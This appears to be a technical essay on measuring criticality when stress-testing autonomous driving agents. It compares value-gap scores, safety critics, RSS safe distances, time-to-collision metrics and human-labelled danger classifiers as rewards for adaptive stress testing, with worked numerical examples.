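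Real reward functions can include penalties for events other than collisions. Hoel and colleagues subtracted 10 points for a collision, 10 for following another vehicle too closely and 1 for starting a lane change. A low value may therefore reflect a crash, a short following distance or a series of lane changes.

A tester can avoid the mixture by training a separate value estimator, or *critic*, on safety alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a critic that estimates the probability of a safety violation for each *option* (a planned course of several actions). On a map with a military zone and a school, it correctly gave high probabilities to options that led into the zone or, during school hours, around the school. An agent that used a critic trained in advance committed almost no violations on that map. When the critic learned during the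 task, violations were 87% and 83% lower than with the two other methods that reliably completed the task.

Such a critic measures something much closer to danger, but it can also be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two designs. The first evaluates only states and uses a standard model of the dynamics to predict which state an action will lead to. Its estimates were far from the true safety value when the real dynamics differed from the model. The second evaluates the state and the action together, and it was more robust to such differences. Neither design would help with the ambulance if the tester trained the critic in the same simulator and on the same inputs as the car.

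### Weighting by what the policy will do

Spielberg and Azaria's idea of weighting each action by its probability seems to correct the ranking of the boxed-in car. The plain variance of that car's Q-values is 14.4, higher than the 8.56 behind the braking car. If the policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, it stays in its lane 99.7% of the time and the weighted variance is only 0.11. This is the same as on the open road and less than the 0.37 behind the braking car, so the weighted variance ranks these three scenes correctly.

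The weighted measure misses the unavoidable collision, because the variance there is 0.004 with or without the weights. More fundamentally, a deep Q-network normally always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so all the weight falls on that action and the weighted variance is exactly zero in every state. A tester could avoid this by adding randomness to the network's choices, but the scores would then depend on how much the tester added.

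Spielberg and Azaria accept that their weighted measure changes with the agent's skill. They compare it to basketball, where a chance to shoot from long range is less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. This makes sense for learning but is awkward for a safety test, because a car that has never learned to swerve around an obstacle would get a low criticality score at the moment when swerving could prevent a crash.

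### Importance from a safety objective

Grushin and colleagues considered measuring criticality against the best possible policy instead of the agent's own, but rejected the idea as impractical because it requires finding that policy first. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) do something similar in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, for environments small enough to make the calculation feasible. Their method needs a model of the environment with all its transition probabilities, a formal safety rule such as "never hit a building", and a required probability of obeying that rule. It ignores the agent's reward and Q-values.

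For each state, the method calculates an optimistic estimate, the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve, and a pessimistic estimate, the lowest. The importance of a state is the largest difference that one action can make to the optimistic estimate:

importance(s) = maxₐ P(s, a) − minₐ P(s, a)

Here P(s, a) is the best achievable probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s. The test then repeats four steps:

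1. It marks a state as safe if even the pessimistic estimate meets the requirement, and as a failure if even the optimistic estimate falls short.
2. It ranks the states by importance.
3. It checks which action the policy takes in the highest-ranked states.
4. It deletes the actions that the policy did not choose there, and recalculates the estimates.

The first counterexample still applies to this formula. The boxed-in car can stay safe with a probability near 1 if it idles and near 0 if it changes lane, so the state's importance is close to the maximum. But the method uses that importance only to decide where to look. Once it finds that the car stays in its lane, it deletes the other actions, and the state's importance drops to zero. By contrast, a solver rewarded by the value gap gets 7 points for every step it keeps the car boxed in, no matter how often the car correctly stays in its lane.

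When a collision is unavoidable, the importance is zero from the start, but the method still records a failure because the optimistic estimate is too low. Pranger and colleagues thus handle both counterexamples by treating importance and danger as separate quantities, since a better formula for the gap would not have been enough on its own.

In a grid with 196 states, the method classified every state after checking the policy's action only 33 times, finding 145 safe states and 51 failures. Choosing states at random required checking almost all of them. In a drone simulation with 25,517 states, the drone's policies at the two highest levels of wind noise were unsafe in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible. The researchers counted these separately from states where no policy could have been safe. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, they grouped similar states and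 tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss unsafe behaviour in the untested states.

Highway traffic has far more states than the skiing game. Du and Driggs-Campbell's network receives four numbers for each of five vehicles, and dividing each of those 20 numbers into only ten ranges would give 10²⁰ states, about 45 trillion times as many. The method also needs the probabilities of the other vehicles' actions. These are hard to obtain, which is why the likelihood term in adaptive stress testing was replaced. The method's guarantees hold only for the model, so the test will miss any hazard the model leaves out. But the model is independent of the tested system and can include ambulances that the system never learned about.

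### Marking the earlier state

A defender of the value gap could accept its low score for an unavoidable collision, because testers can learn nothing more about the car's decisions once it cannot escape. The useful moment to test is the last one at which the car could still have avoided the collision.

Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) make this argument precise in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. They call a state *bad* if every policy is certain to end in a safety violation from there. A *boundary state* is not bad itself, but at least one action can lead from it to a bad state. They start their tests at and around boundary states, because an agent placed in a bad state will fail whatever it does. To find boundary states, they search for a way to complete the task and backtrack whenever the search reaches a violation. In Super Mario Bros., one agent failed about 38%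 of the simplest set of boundary tests, and a safer agent failed 10%. Tests that started a few steps before or after the boundary exposed further failures.

This answers much of the second counterexample well. If a crash becomes unavoidable only in the last two steps of a 40-step run, the low scores of those steps barely affect the search, provided that the gap was large just before. The boxed-in car is a bigger problem because it can earn undeserved rewards throughout the run. It is also a boundary state, as one lane change would cause a crash. Like Pranger and colleagues, Tappler and colleagues avoid the difficulty by letting the agent act from the state and recording whether it fails.

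The reply works less well when danger builds up gradually. Suppose a car approaches a blind junction slightly too fast, and each step without braking adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a crash. If a crash lowers the return by 20 points, each delay lowers the expected return by only 1 point. With one good action and four that are worse by 1 point, the gap is 0.8. Ten such steps add about 50 percentage points to the risk, yet each one scores far below the harmless boxed-in car.

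The software's own warning may also come too late. At a tolerance of 0.5, the safety margin of Grushin and colleagues' Q-learning agent averaged 0.99 four steps before its ship was destroyed, close to its overall average of 0.97. It fell to 0.50 two steps before the loss. Their A3C agent gave an earlier signal, with a margin of 0.82 four steps before the loss, compared with an average of 3.09. The Q-learning agent's weaker result is more relevant here because that agent, like the car Du and Driggs-Campbell tested, uses a deep Q-network.

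Searching for boundary states directly does not depend on Q-values, but it can also miss dangers. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that Tappler and colleagues' method relies on a single successful run whose boundary states lead to all the unsafe states. In a complex environment, many dangers will be far from that run.

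Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that a definition of criticality should include features of the surrounding environment, and they propose learning it from human judgements. Their counterexamples support including the environment better than they support using human judgements. They show that accurate Q-values can rank safe following as more critical than an emergency, which is a strong reason to measure danger separately. But a critic trained only on collisions would also rank the four scenes correctly, and so might a formula based on the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles.

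## How is danger measured from the whole traffic scene?

An observer can estimate danger from the vehicles' positions and motion alone, without Q-values. Traffic researchers did this long before self-driving cars. General Motors popularised the study of near-crashes in 1968 as a supplement to accident records, and engineers have since devised dozens of formulas for scoring them.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) reviews these formulas, which the self-driving field calls *criticality metrics*. Each one takes a traffic scene and returns a number. The number is meant to measure criticality, defined as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Unlike the value gap, this definition covers everyone in the scene and concerns what happens if the traffic carries on. The metrics treat each road user as a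 black box, so a tester can apply the same metric to any driving software or to a human driver.

### Time to collision, headway and required deceleration

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at speed v₁ behind a car with speed v₂, and the gap between them is d. Three common metrics use only these numbers:

- *Time to collision* (TTC) is d / (v₁ − v₂), the time until the two cars collide if both keep their present speed. It is infinite if the ego vehicle is not closing the gap.
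- *Time headway* is d / v₁, the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the place where the car ahead is now.
- *Required deceleration* is (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d, the constant braking that just prevents a collision if the car ahead keeps its speed. It is zero if the gap is not closing.

If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 m behind a car at 20 m/s, the TTC is 4 seconds, the headway is 1.3 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.25 m/s². The *brake threat number* is the required deceleration divided by the ego vehicle's maximum deceleration. If it is 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash.

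TTC and required deceleration give correct results for both of Du and Driggs-Campbell's counterexamples to the value gap. The boxed-in car travels at the same speed as the car ahead, so its TTC is infinite and its required deceleration is zero, no matter how dangerous a lane change would be. Just before an unavoidable collision, the TTC is very short and the required deceleration is more than the brakes can deliver.

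But two cars travelling at 30 m/s, one 2 metres behind the other, also have an infinite TTC. The formula assumes that both cars continue their present motion, so it does not account for the possibility that the lead car brakes.

### The RSS safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is built around that possibility. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), define a safe following distance as one at which the rear car will not hit the front car, whatever the front car does within set limits. They call any shorter distance *dangerous*. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

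d_min = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v₂² / 2b_max

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula describes a worst case. During its response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at the highest permitted rate, a, and then brakes at b_min, the least braking the rules require. The front car brakes at b_max, the assumed maximum. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

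Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m apart. Their speeds are equal, so the TTC is infinite. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15.3 metres while responding and reaches 31 m/s, then needs 31² / (2 × 4) = 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15.3 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres, almost twice the actual gap.

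| Car ahead (ego vehicle at 30 m/s) | TTC | Headway | Required deceleration | RSS safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 90 m away | Infinite | 3.0 s | 0 | 79 m |
| 30 m/s, 40 m away | Infinite | 1.3 s | 0 | 79 m |
| 20 m/s, 40 m away | 4 s | 1.3 s | 1.25 m/s² | 110 m |
| 10 m/s, 20 m away | 1 s | 0.7 s | 10 m/s² | 129 m |

When the speeds match, TTC and required deceleration are the same at 90 metres as at 40 metres, although the shorter gap leaves much less room for error. Headway does not change when the car ahead slows from 30 to 20 m/s, although the gap has begun to close. The RSS safe distance depends on the speeds, not the gap. It is 79 metres in the first two rows, so a gap of 90 metres is safe and one of 40 metres is not, and it rises to 110 metres when the car ahead slows to 20 m/s. However, the usual RSS test checks only whether the gap is too short, and its result is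 the same in the last three rows.

The infinite TTC and the 79-metre safe distance are both correct under their own assumptions. If the front car never brakes, the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car reacts only as well as the formula assumes, the rear car hits it at about 64 km/h. RSS identifies scenes where a crash is possible, while TTC identifies those where one is already developing. A search rewarded for every step below the RSS distance could accumulate reward from long stretches of uneventful close following, much as a search that uses the value gap can with the boxed-in car.

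### The proper response and who is to blame

RSS also specifies what each driver must do once a situation becomes dangerous, called the *proper response*. In the example, the rear car may accelerate by no more than 2 m/s² during its response time. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². If the cars collide, whoever broke these rules is to blame.

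The rules differ when two cars drive towards each other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, explains that the cars then share responsibility and both have to brake. With the same numbers as before, each car needs 135 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 271 metres.

A similar formula applies to sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both the forward and the sideways distances are too short. The cars beside the boxed-in ego vehicle therefore pose no danger as long as they keep far enough to the side. When both distances are too short, the drivers must brake if the forward distance became unsafe last, or stop moving sideways if the sideways distance did.

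RSS is meant to ensure that a car does not cause an accident, but the car may still be involved in one, as *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains. Because RSS makes worst-case assumptions, the car does not need to predict what other drivers intend. However, a proper response under RSS can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method. Westhofen and colleagues add that RSS does not cover some cases involving slopes, changing road surfaces and errors in the car's perception.

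### Choosing a metric

All the formulas above work best when one car follows another. At an intersection, TTC is often infinite even during a near miss, because it is finite only when both vehicles are predicted to be in the same place at the same time. Suppose the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car, and the car reaches the crossing point half a second after the ego vehicle has left it. In a model that treats vehicles as points, the TTC is infinite throughout. *Post-encroachment time* measures that half-second, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it.

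Westhofen and colleagues propose choosing metrics by elimination. The tester lists and ranks the application's requirements, assesses every available metric against them, and then takes the requirements in turn, discarding the metrics that fail each one. If no metric remains, the tester must relax a requirement or find more metrics.

The researchers tried this on a search for critical left turns across oncoming traffic, starting with 43 metrics. They rejected TTC because simple motion models may not predict a collision for long enough at an intersection, and headway because it is designed for following another vehicle. They rejected the RSS test because it gives only a yes or no result, while an optimisation algorithm needs a measure of which of two scenes is worse. Fourteen metrics remained, including post-encroachment time, required acceleration and several estimates of collision probability.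 The researchers relied largely on their own judgement in eliminating metrics, since they found no published evidence for many of the properties they assessed.

The list is also less varied than its length suggests, because many of the metrics carry nearly the same information. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared TTC, headway, required deceleration and the total time that TTC stays below 2 seconds. They applied these metrics to errors by object-detection software on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. In each error, the software either missed a real vehicle or reported one that wasn't there. Every pair of metrics had a rank correlation above 0.69 in magnitude, and the researchers conclude that any one metric largely subsumes the others.

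That is a little too strong, because a rank correlation of 0.69 means that two metrics share slightly less than half of the variation in their rankings, and the table above gives examples where they disagree. The figure also comes from a single setting, with a deliberately loose filter that admitted almost every object the car could hit. Still, some overlap is unavoidable when the formulas all use the same gap and speeds, so adding headway to TTC does not provide independent confirmation.

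A different kind of metric adds more information. Kaul and colleagues also calculated the sideways acceleration needed to steer around each object, and its correlations with the four established metrics were all below 0.15 in magnitude. Another of their metrics, the peak braking that a missed object would require, accounts for the other vehicle's acceleration. Of 3,237 missed objects that required more than 3 m/s² of braking, 42% never had a TTC below 2 seconds. Not all of these were dangers that TTC overlooked, because among missed cars that required at least 4 m/s² of braking, about 90% were not in the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres.

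### Pedestrians and cyclists

Pedestrians can stop or turn almost at once, so extending their present motion in a straight line is a poor prediction. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested existing metrics on simulated accidents with about 5.5 million labelled objects. They count an object as critical if the car has to notice it to avoid a dangerous situation. For pedestrians, the results were:

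| Metric | Share of critical pedestrians found | Share of flagged pedestrians that were critical |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 3% | 99% |
| RSS | 28% | 61% |
| Time to accident | 97% | 9% |
| The new pedestrian metric | 45% | 96% |

Time to collision (TTC) is almost always right when it flags a pedestrian as critical, but it misses nearly all of the critical ones. *Time to accident*, which is the TTC when someone starts to take evasive action, has the opposite fault of flagging too many pedestrians. The new metric estimates the area a pedestrian could reach within a few seconds at a fast walk, shifted slightly forwards because turning round takes time. It flags the pedestrian if this area overlaps the area the vehicle could reach. It also flags any pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance.

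The comparison favours the new metric because the scenes were labelled by two rules rather than by people, and one of those rules is very similar to the metric. That rule checked whether the ego vehicle's path crossed the area that an object could reach. The other combined TTC, RSS and an index of crash severity. Even with this advantage, the metric missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

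Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a classifier for all road users, including cyclists. It found 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical. RSS found 24%, and 70% of the objects it flagged were critical. This mostly shows that a classifier can learn the labelling rules. The researchers also set the classifier's decision threshold using the test data, so its scores are higher than they would be on new scenes.

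### Steering a search with scene measures

Scene measures are popular in search-based testing because a simulator already has all the positions and speeds. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), an evolutionary algorithm varies the starting conditions of a scene with one ego vehicle and one hostile vehicle. Runs without a collision score higher the closer the vehicles come, and runs with one score higher the faster the vehicles hit each other. The algorithm also groups scenarios by the angles between the vehicles at the most critical moment, so it keeps several kinds of near miss, not only the worst one.

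When danger is measured by minimum distance, every collision counts as a success for the tester, including those the ego vehicle did nothing to cause. Corso and colleagues used RSS to exclude those from adaptive stress testing. At each time step, they checked whether the car's behaviour was a proper response. A collision counted as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeded a chosen limit. They also replaced the distance term in the penalty for an unsuccessful run with one based on this share. Their formula subtracts the share, which would steer the search away from improper driving, so the sign has to be reversed to get the effect they intended.

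They tested both rewards in the crosswalk scene with one pedestrian and drew 1,000 action sequences from each trained search policy. With the ordinary reward, the car did not behave improperly in most collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In a typical case, sensor errors caused the car to drive on when the pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

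The second kind of crash is much more useful to an engineer. The new reward counts only collisions that involve improper behaviour, which partly explains the shift towards them, but the search still had to find them. The test was small, however, and used a simple driver model.

Researchers can also use scene measures to select which moments a search learns from. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, by Feng, Sun and colleagues, trains a neural network to control the traffic around the ego vehicle. Nearly all of the network's experience is useless, because most manoeuvres by other vehicles have no effect on whether the ego vehicle crashes. The researchers therefore remove the uncritical states from the training data and connect the remaining critical states directly.

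In their theory, a state s is uncritical if every action a by the surrounding traffic has the same expected result:

v(s) = q(s, a) for all a

This is the same as a value gap of zero, except that the Q-values belong to the traffic's controller, whose reward depends on whether the ego vehicle crashes. Nobody knows these values before training, so Feng and colleagues use a deliberately generous outside estimate of the crash rate over about the next second.

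In one experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the ego vehicle crashed. The filter removed 99.3% of time steps as uncritical. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all steps made no progress. In one crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the ego vehicle to brake, and another changed lanes into it 2.8 seconds later. The filter had removed the 28 uncritical steps in between, which made it easier to connect the cut-in with the crash.

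The method was mainly used to estimate how often a car crashes in normal traffic. In the tests, the surrounding traffic mostly behaves normally but occasionally makes a hostile manoeuvre, and the researchers weight each crash by how likely the same events would be on a real road. On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests for an estimate that would take 190 million tests in ordinary traffic. When the researchers drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks, the estimates needed 156 and 117 tests instead of more than 20 million. The simulated drivers followed simplified models, so the crash rates do not apply directly to public roads.

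This is the strongest evidence that a scene measure can make testing more efficient. The proof that training remains unbiased requires the filter to keep every state that matters, but not to rank dangers correctly. If a hazard develops too slowly for the one-second estimate to detect, the network never learns from the hazard's early stages.

### Danger, fault and avoidability

Minimum distance and the RSS reward produce different crashes because they target different properties. *Danger* is how likely and how severe a crash would be, *fault* is whether the ego vehicle broke a rule, and *avoidability* is whether it could still have prevented the crash.

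A crash can be avoidable even when the ego vehicle is not at fault. Suppose, with the cars in the worked example, that the other car cuts in 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, at the same speed, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The sideways distance became unsafe last, so under the rules that Corso and colleagues used, the ego vehicle responds properly by not moving sideways. It could drive straight into the other car without being at fault. Yet if it braked equally hard after half a second, it would stop with 25 metres to spare. A search for faults would discard this crash, even though a developer needs to know that the ego vehicle failed to brake.

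A crash can also be unavoidable once the car ahead brakes, yet still be the ego vehicle's fault for following too closely. At 30 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 15 metres during a half-second delay before braking. If it is only 10 metres behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s², it cannot brake in time.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a good test must be critical but still leave the ego vehicle a safe way to respond. Otherwise the result is a *false rejection*, in which a car fails a test that no car could pass. They cite an analysis in which other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 crashes produced by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for hostile traffic manoeuvres. The share varies widely between methods, and for another tool, DriveFuzz, it was 10 out of 31.

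Li and colleagues also warn of *false acceptance*, in which a car passes a test by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle is merging onto a road at the same constant speed as an approaching car, and the two collide if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their starting distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, the ego vehicle will pass even if it ignores all other traffic. Li and colleagues therefore require a test to force the ego vehicle to change its speed.

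On this basis, they define one test as more critical than another if every safe way of driving through it would also be safe in the other, but not the reverse. As the traffic becomes more restrictive, the set of safe responses shrinks, and the most critical fair test is the last one before the set is empty. This gives the search a clear upper limit, which TTC and minimum distance lack. But the definition cannot rank two tests if each permits a safe response that the other does not. It is also hard to apply, because determining whether a safe response exists can be as difficult as designing the driving software. Li and colleagues calculate the limit only for simple conflicts with one other vehicle that has the right of way.

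Another proposed condition is that the surrounding traffic obeys the rules, so a crash with a driver who runs a stop sign would not count against the ego vehicle. This condition is less convincing because real drivers do run stop signs, and the ego vehicle can often brake or swerve in time. Requiring that a safe response exists already removes the impossible tests while keeping the avoidable crashes that someone else started.

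Even with a perfect ranking, a tester could not run only the hardest tests, because a car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems, and most of them passed some hard tests but failed easier ones.

### What the tester still has to choose

Scene measures do not depend on what the driving software has learned, but most need a threshold that people must choose. Kaul and colleagues class a TTC of 1 to 2 seconds as critical and anything above 3 seconds as safe. For *time to brake*, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a crash, Westhofen and colleagues report limits of 0.4 seconds in one application and 1 second in others. A limit that suits an emergency system may miss too many critical scenes when a researcher uses it to search recorded drives. A search can avoid the threshold by using the measure's raw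 value as its reward, but when that value is infinite for many scenes, the search cannot tell which of them are closer to danger.

The parameters matter at least as much. In the worked example, raising the rear car's assumed minimum braking from 4 to 8 m/s² cuts the RSS safe distance from 79 metres to 19. The classification of the same 40-metre gap changes from dangerous to safe at about 5.9 m/s². Corso and colleagues advise industrial users to choose these parameters carefully because they affect which failures the search will find.

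Most of the formulas also compare only two vehicles at a time. A tester can calculate them for every pair and keep the worst result, but this may miss a danger that the vehicles create together. In one of the crashes that Feng and colleagues generated, one vehicle cut in ahead, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right. The ego vehicle might have been able to avoid any one of them, but the other two blocked its escape. Some metrics cover the whole scene by adding up risk scores for every vehicle, lane marking and road edge, but somebody has to decide how much each one should count.

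## How do human danger labels train a classifier that guides the search?

Du and Driggs-Campbell have people mark simulated moments as dangerous or not, then train a neural network, called a *danger classifier*, to predict their answers. The search earns a reward for reaching states that the classifier scores highly. Under this definition, a critical state is one that a person would call dangerous, so the researchers don't have to decide by hand how much each vehicle and each kind of threat should count.

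### Collecting and labelling states

The training drives can come from random simulation, which gives ordinary traffic with few emergencies, or from AST with a simple reward based on the distance to the car ahead, which gives many more crashes and near misses. The researchers cut each drive into separate states, and people label each state 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is not. The paper's title refers to domain experts, but the paper doesn't identify the labellers or report how many there were or how many states they labelled.

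Using AST at this stage saves a lot of work. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a similar classifier for video games and estimated the human time C that it needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per label, ρ is the number of states a person has to look at for each bad one, and N is the number of bad examples the classifier needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the mistakes, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

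At the same labelling speed, a tester who wants 1,000 dangerous driving states needs 222 hours if one state in 1,000 is dangerous, but 53 minutes if AST raises the share to one in four. However, a search guided by the distance ahead mostly finds danger ahead, so the classifier's training data may include few examples of a vehicle cutting in from the side.

Before training, Du and Driggs-Campbell balance the data so that dangerous and safe states are about equally common. Otherwise the network could do well by calling almost everything safe. But balancing inflates the danger scores. Suppose 5% of all states are dangerous, and people label 10% of one kind of state dangerous, odds of 1 to 9. Balancing multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the network learns a score of 68% for these states. Balancing doesn't change how states rank, but the search adds up their scores, so the size of the scores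 matters too.

### What the classifier receives and predicts

The classifier's input has three parts:

- the ego vehicle's current action
- the commands that the search gives to the eight nearest vehicles
- the ego vehicle's own observation, which is the position and velocity of the five nearest vehicles.

With one number for each command, this makes 1 + 8 + 20 = 29 numbers.

Including the ego vehicle's action matters because a person would probably call the boxed-in car safe while it idles and dangerous once it starts to change lane. The traffic and the Q-values are the same at both moments, so the value gap is 7 at both, but the classifier can give them different scores. The neighbours' commands help because a car that has just received the command to brake is still moving at its old speed. All of this information is available from outside the driving software, so the method also works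 on systems without Q-values.

The classifier's input includes the commands of the sixth, seventh and eighth vehicles but not their positions, so the classifier can detect that one of them is braking but not where it is. Du and Driggs-Campbell say that a tester can also use the simulator's internal state if it is accessible. For future work, they suggest using raw images to capture more of how a scene develops in space and time.

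For each state, the network outputs the probabilities that the state is dangerous and that it isn't. Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −log of the probability that the network gave to the person's answer. If the person chose "dangerous", the loss is 0.11 when the network gave that answer a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gave 0.5, and 2.30 when it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

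The network is *Bayesian*, meaning it has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so each run can give a slightly different prediction for the same state. Du and Driggs-Campbell run every state through the network n times and calculate the mean μ and variance σ² of the predictions. The mean is the danger score, and the variance indicates how uncertain that score is. Hoel and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble of ten driving networks in much the same way.

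### The reward formula

The human-label reward replaces the standard AST reward with the following:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure state | 0 |
| Time has run out without a failure | −∞ |
| Any other step | (1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h(s) |

The heuristic h(s) is the distance from the ego vehicle to the nearest car ahead in its lane. The constant β scales the danger score, which is at most 1, to about the size of this distance. The paper gives no value for β or n. In the worked examples below, β is 40. The "confident" predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the "unsure" ones are half 0.1 and half 0.9. The last column subtracts the heuristic term instead of adding it.

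| Prediction | Distance ahead | μ | σ² | Reward as printed | Heuristic subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, dangerous | 10 m | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Confident, safe | 10 m | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unsure | 10 m | 0.5 | 0.16 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Unsure | 100 m | 0.5 | 0.16 | 32.8 | 0.8 |

The sign in the printed formula looks wrong. As printed, the reward rises as the car ahead gets farther away, so an unsure prediction with 100 metres of clear road gets almost as much reward as a confident prediction of danger, whereas the general AST formula subtracts the heuristic. Du and Driggs-Campbell also expect their distance heuristic to do well on a test of unsafe following distances, which makes sense only if shorter distances give a higher reward. They probably used a negative or inverted distance in the experiment and simplified the notation.

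The weighting has a more serious problem. Du and Driggs-Campbell want the heuristic to take over when the classifier is uncertain, but the variance can never be large enough. Every prediction p is between 0 and 1, so p² is never greater than p, and the average of p² is at most μ. Therefore:

σ² = average of p² − μ² ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ) ≤ 0.25

The heuristic gets at most a quarter of the weight, and only if half the predictions are 0 and the other half are 1. Predictions spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 indicate considerable doubt, but their variance is only 0.013, so the heuristic gets 1.3% of the weight. It can still affect the reward when the distance is much larger than β, as in the last row of the table. In most uncertain states, though, the search follows the classifier's average prediction. A tester could fix this by multiplying the variance by 4, so the weight runs from 0 to 1.

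### What the search is paid to find

Standard AST penalizes the solver for every step. The human-label reward instead rewards it for every dangerous step and gives nothing for the crash itself, so the solver gets the highest total by keeping the car in danger for as long as possible and causing a crash just before time runs out. A long, mildly dangerous drive can therefore receive more points than a short, very dangerous one. Ignoring the small variance terms, 40 steps with a score of 0.3 receive 480 points, while ten steps with a score of 0.9 receive 360.

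This is partly deliberate. Du and Driggs-Campbell assume that failures result from several unsafe states in combination, and that a tester learns more from a run with more unsafe behaviour. This assumption is reasonable if the car makes three different bad lane changes before it crashes, but less useful if the car follows too closely for 40 steps, because the later steps add little information. The sign of the heuristic also affects the comparison with the distance baseline. If that baseline subtracts the distance at every step, it favours early crashes, so the two rewards differ in the run length they encourage as well as in how they define danger.

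A tester who wants only guidance towards a crash can reward changes in danger instead of danger itself. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) adds the *closure rate*, the reduction in distance since the last step, to the AST reward. If the distance shrinks from 40 metres to zero, the closure rates add up to 40 whether this takes 5 steps or 50. This is *potential-based reward shaping*, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. Rewarding the change in the danger score between states would have the same effect, but would remove the preference for runs with a lot of unsafe behaviour.

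The −∞ penalty is also difficult to use literally. Monte Carlo tree search, the solver in this experiment, normally scores a branch by the average result of the runs through it, so a single run without a crash would make that average −∞ permanently. A working version needs a large finite penalty or a solver that keeps the best result. Giving every run without a crash the same penalty also removes the standard formula's information about which of those runs came closest to a crash.

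Without a likelihood term, the solver is also not penalised for an unlikely coincidence, such as all eight neighbours suddenly hemming in the ego vehicle. Moss and colleagues handle an unknown distribution by running the simulator several times and fitting a probability model to the recorded sensor errors. Fitting such a model to the joint commands of eight drivers is much harder.

Newer scenario generators keep traffic realistic by starting from a learned model of human driving. *SaFeR* (2026) describes a method that chooses hostile behaviour only from motions that are likely under such a model. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that a tuned generator usually has one fixed compromise between hostility and realism, and proposes a model whose balance the tester can adjust later. A danger classifier could work with either approach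 by choosing among plausible manoeuvres. It would then need no likelihood term of its own, but the tester would need a good traffic model.

### Learning from crashes instead of people

A classifier can also learn from simulator outcomes, without human labels. Moss (2021) tested this in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a simple driver model approaching a stopped vehicle on a three-lane highway. AST added errors to the vehicles' apparent positions. Moss ran 1,000 drives with the standard reward and recorded each drive's final distance and closure rate, and whether it ended in a crash.

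Moss's best-fitting model uses one bell curve for the crashes and another for the safe endings. It scores a new state by how much closer it is to the crashes than to the safe endings, with each distance measured relative to that group's spread. He added this score to the ordinary AST reward and kept the likelihood term. In a scene with large position errors, the share of runs that crashed rose from 14% to 64%. With smaller errors, it rose from 0.4% to 13%, although the training data contained only three crashes, the minimum needed to fit a two-dimensional bell curve.

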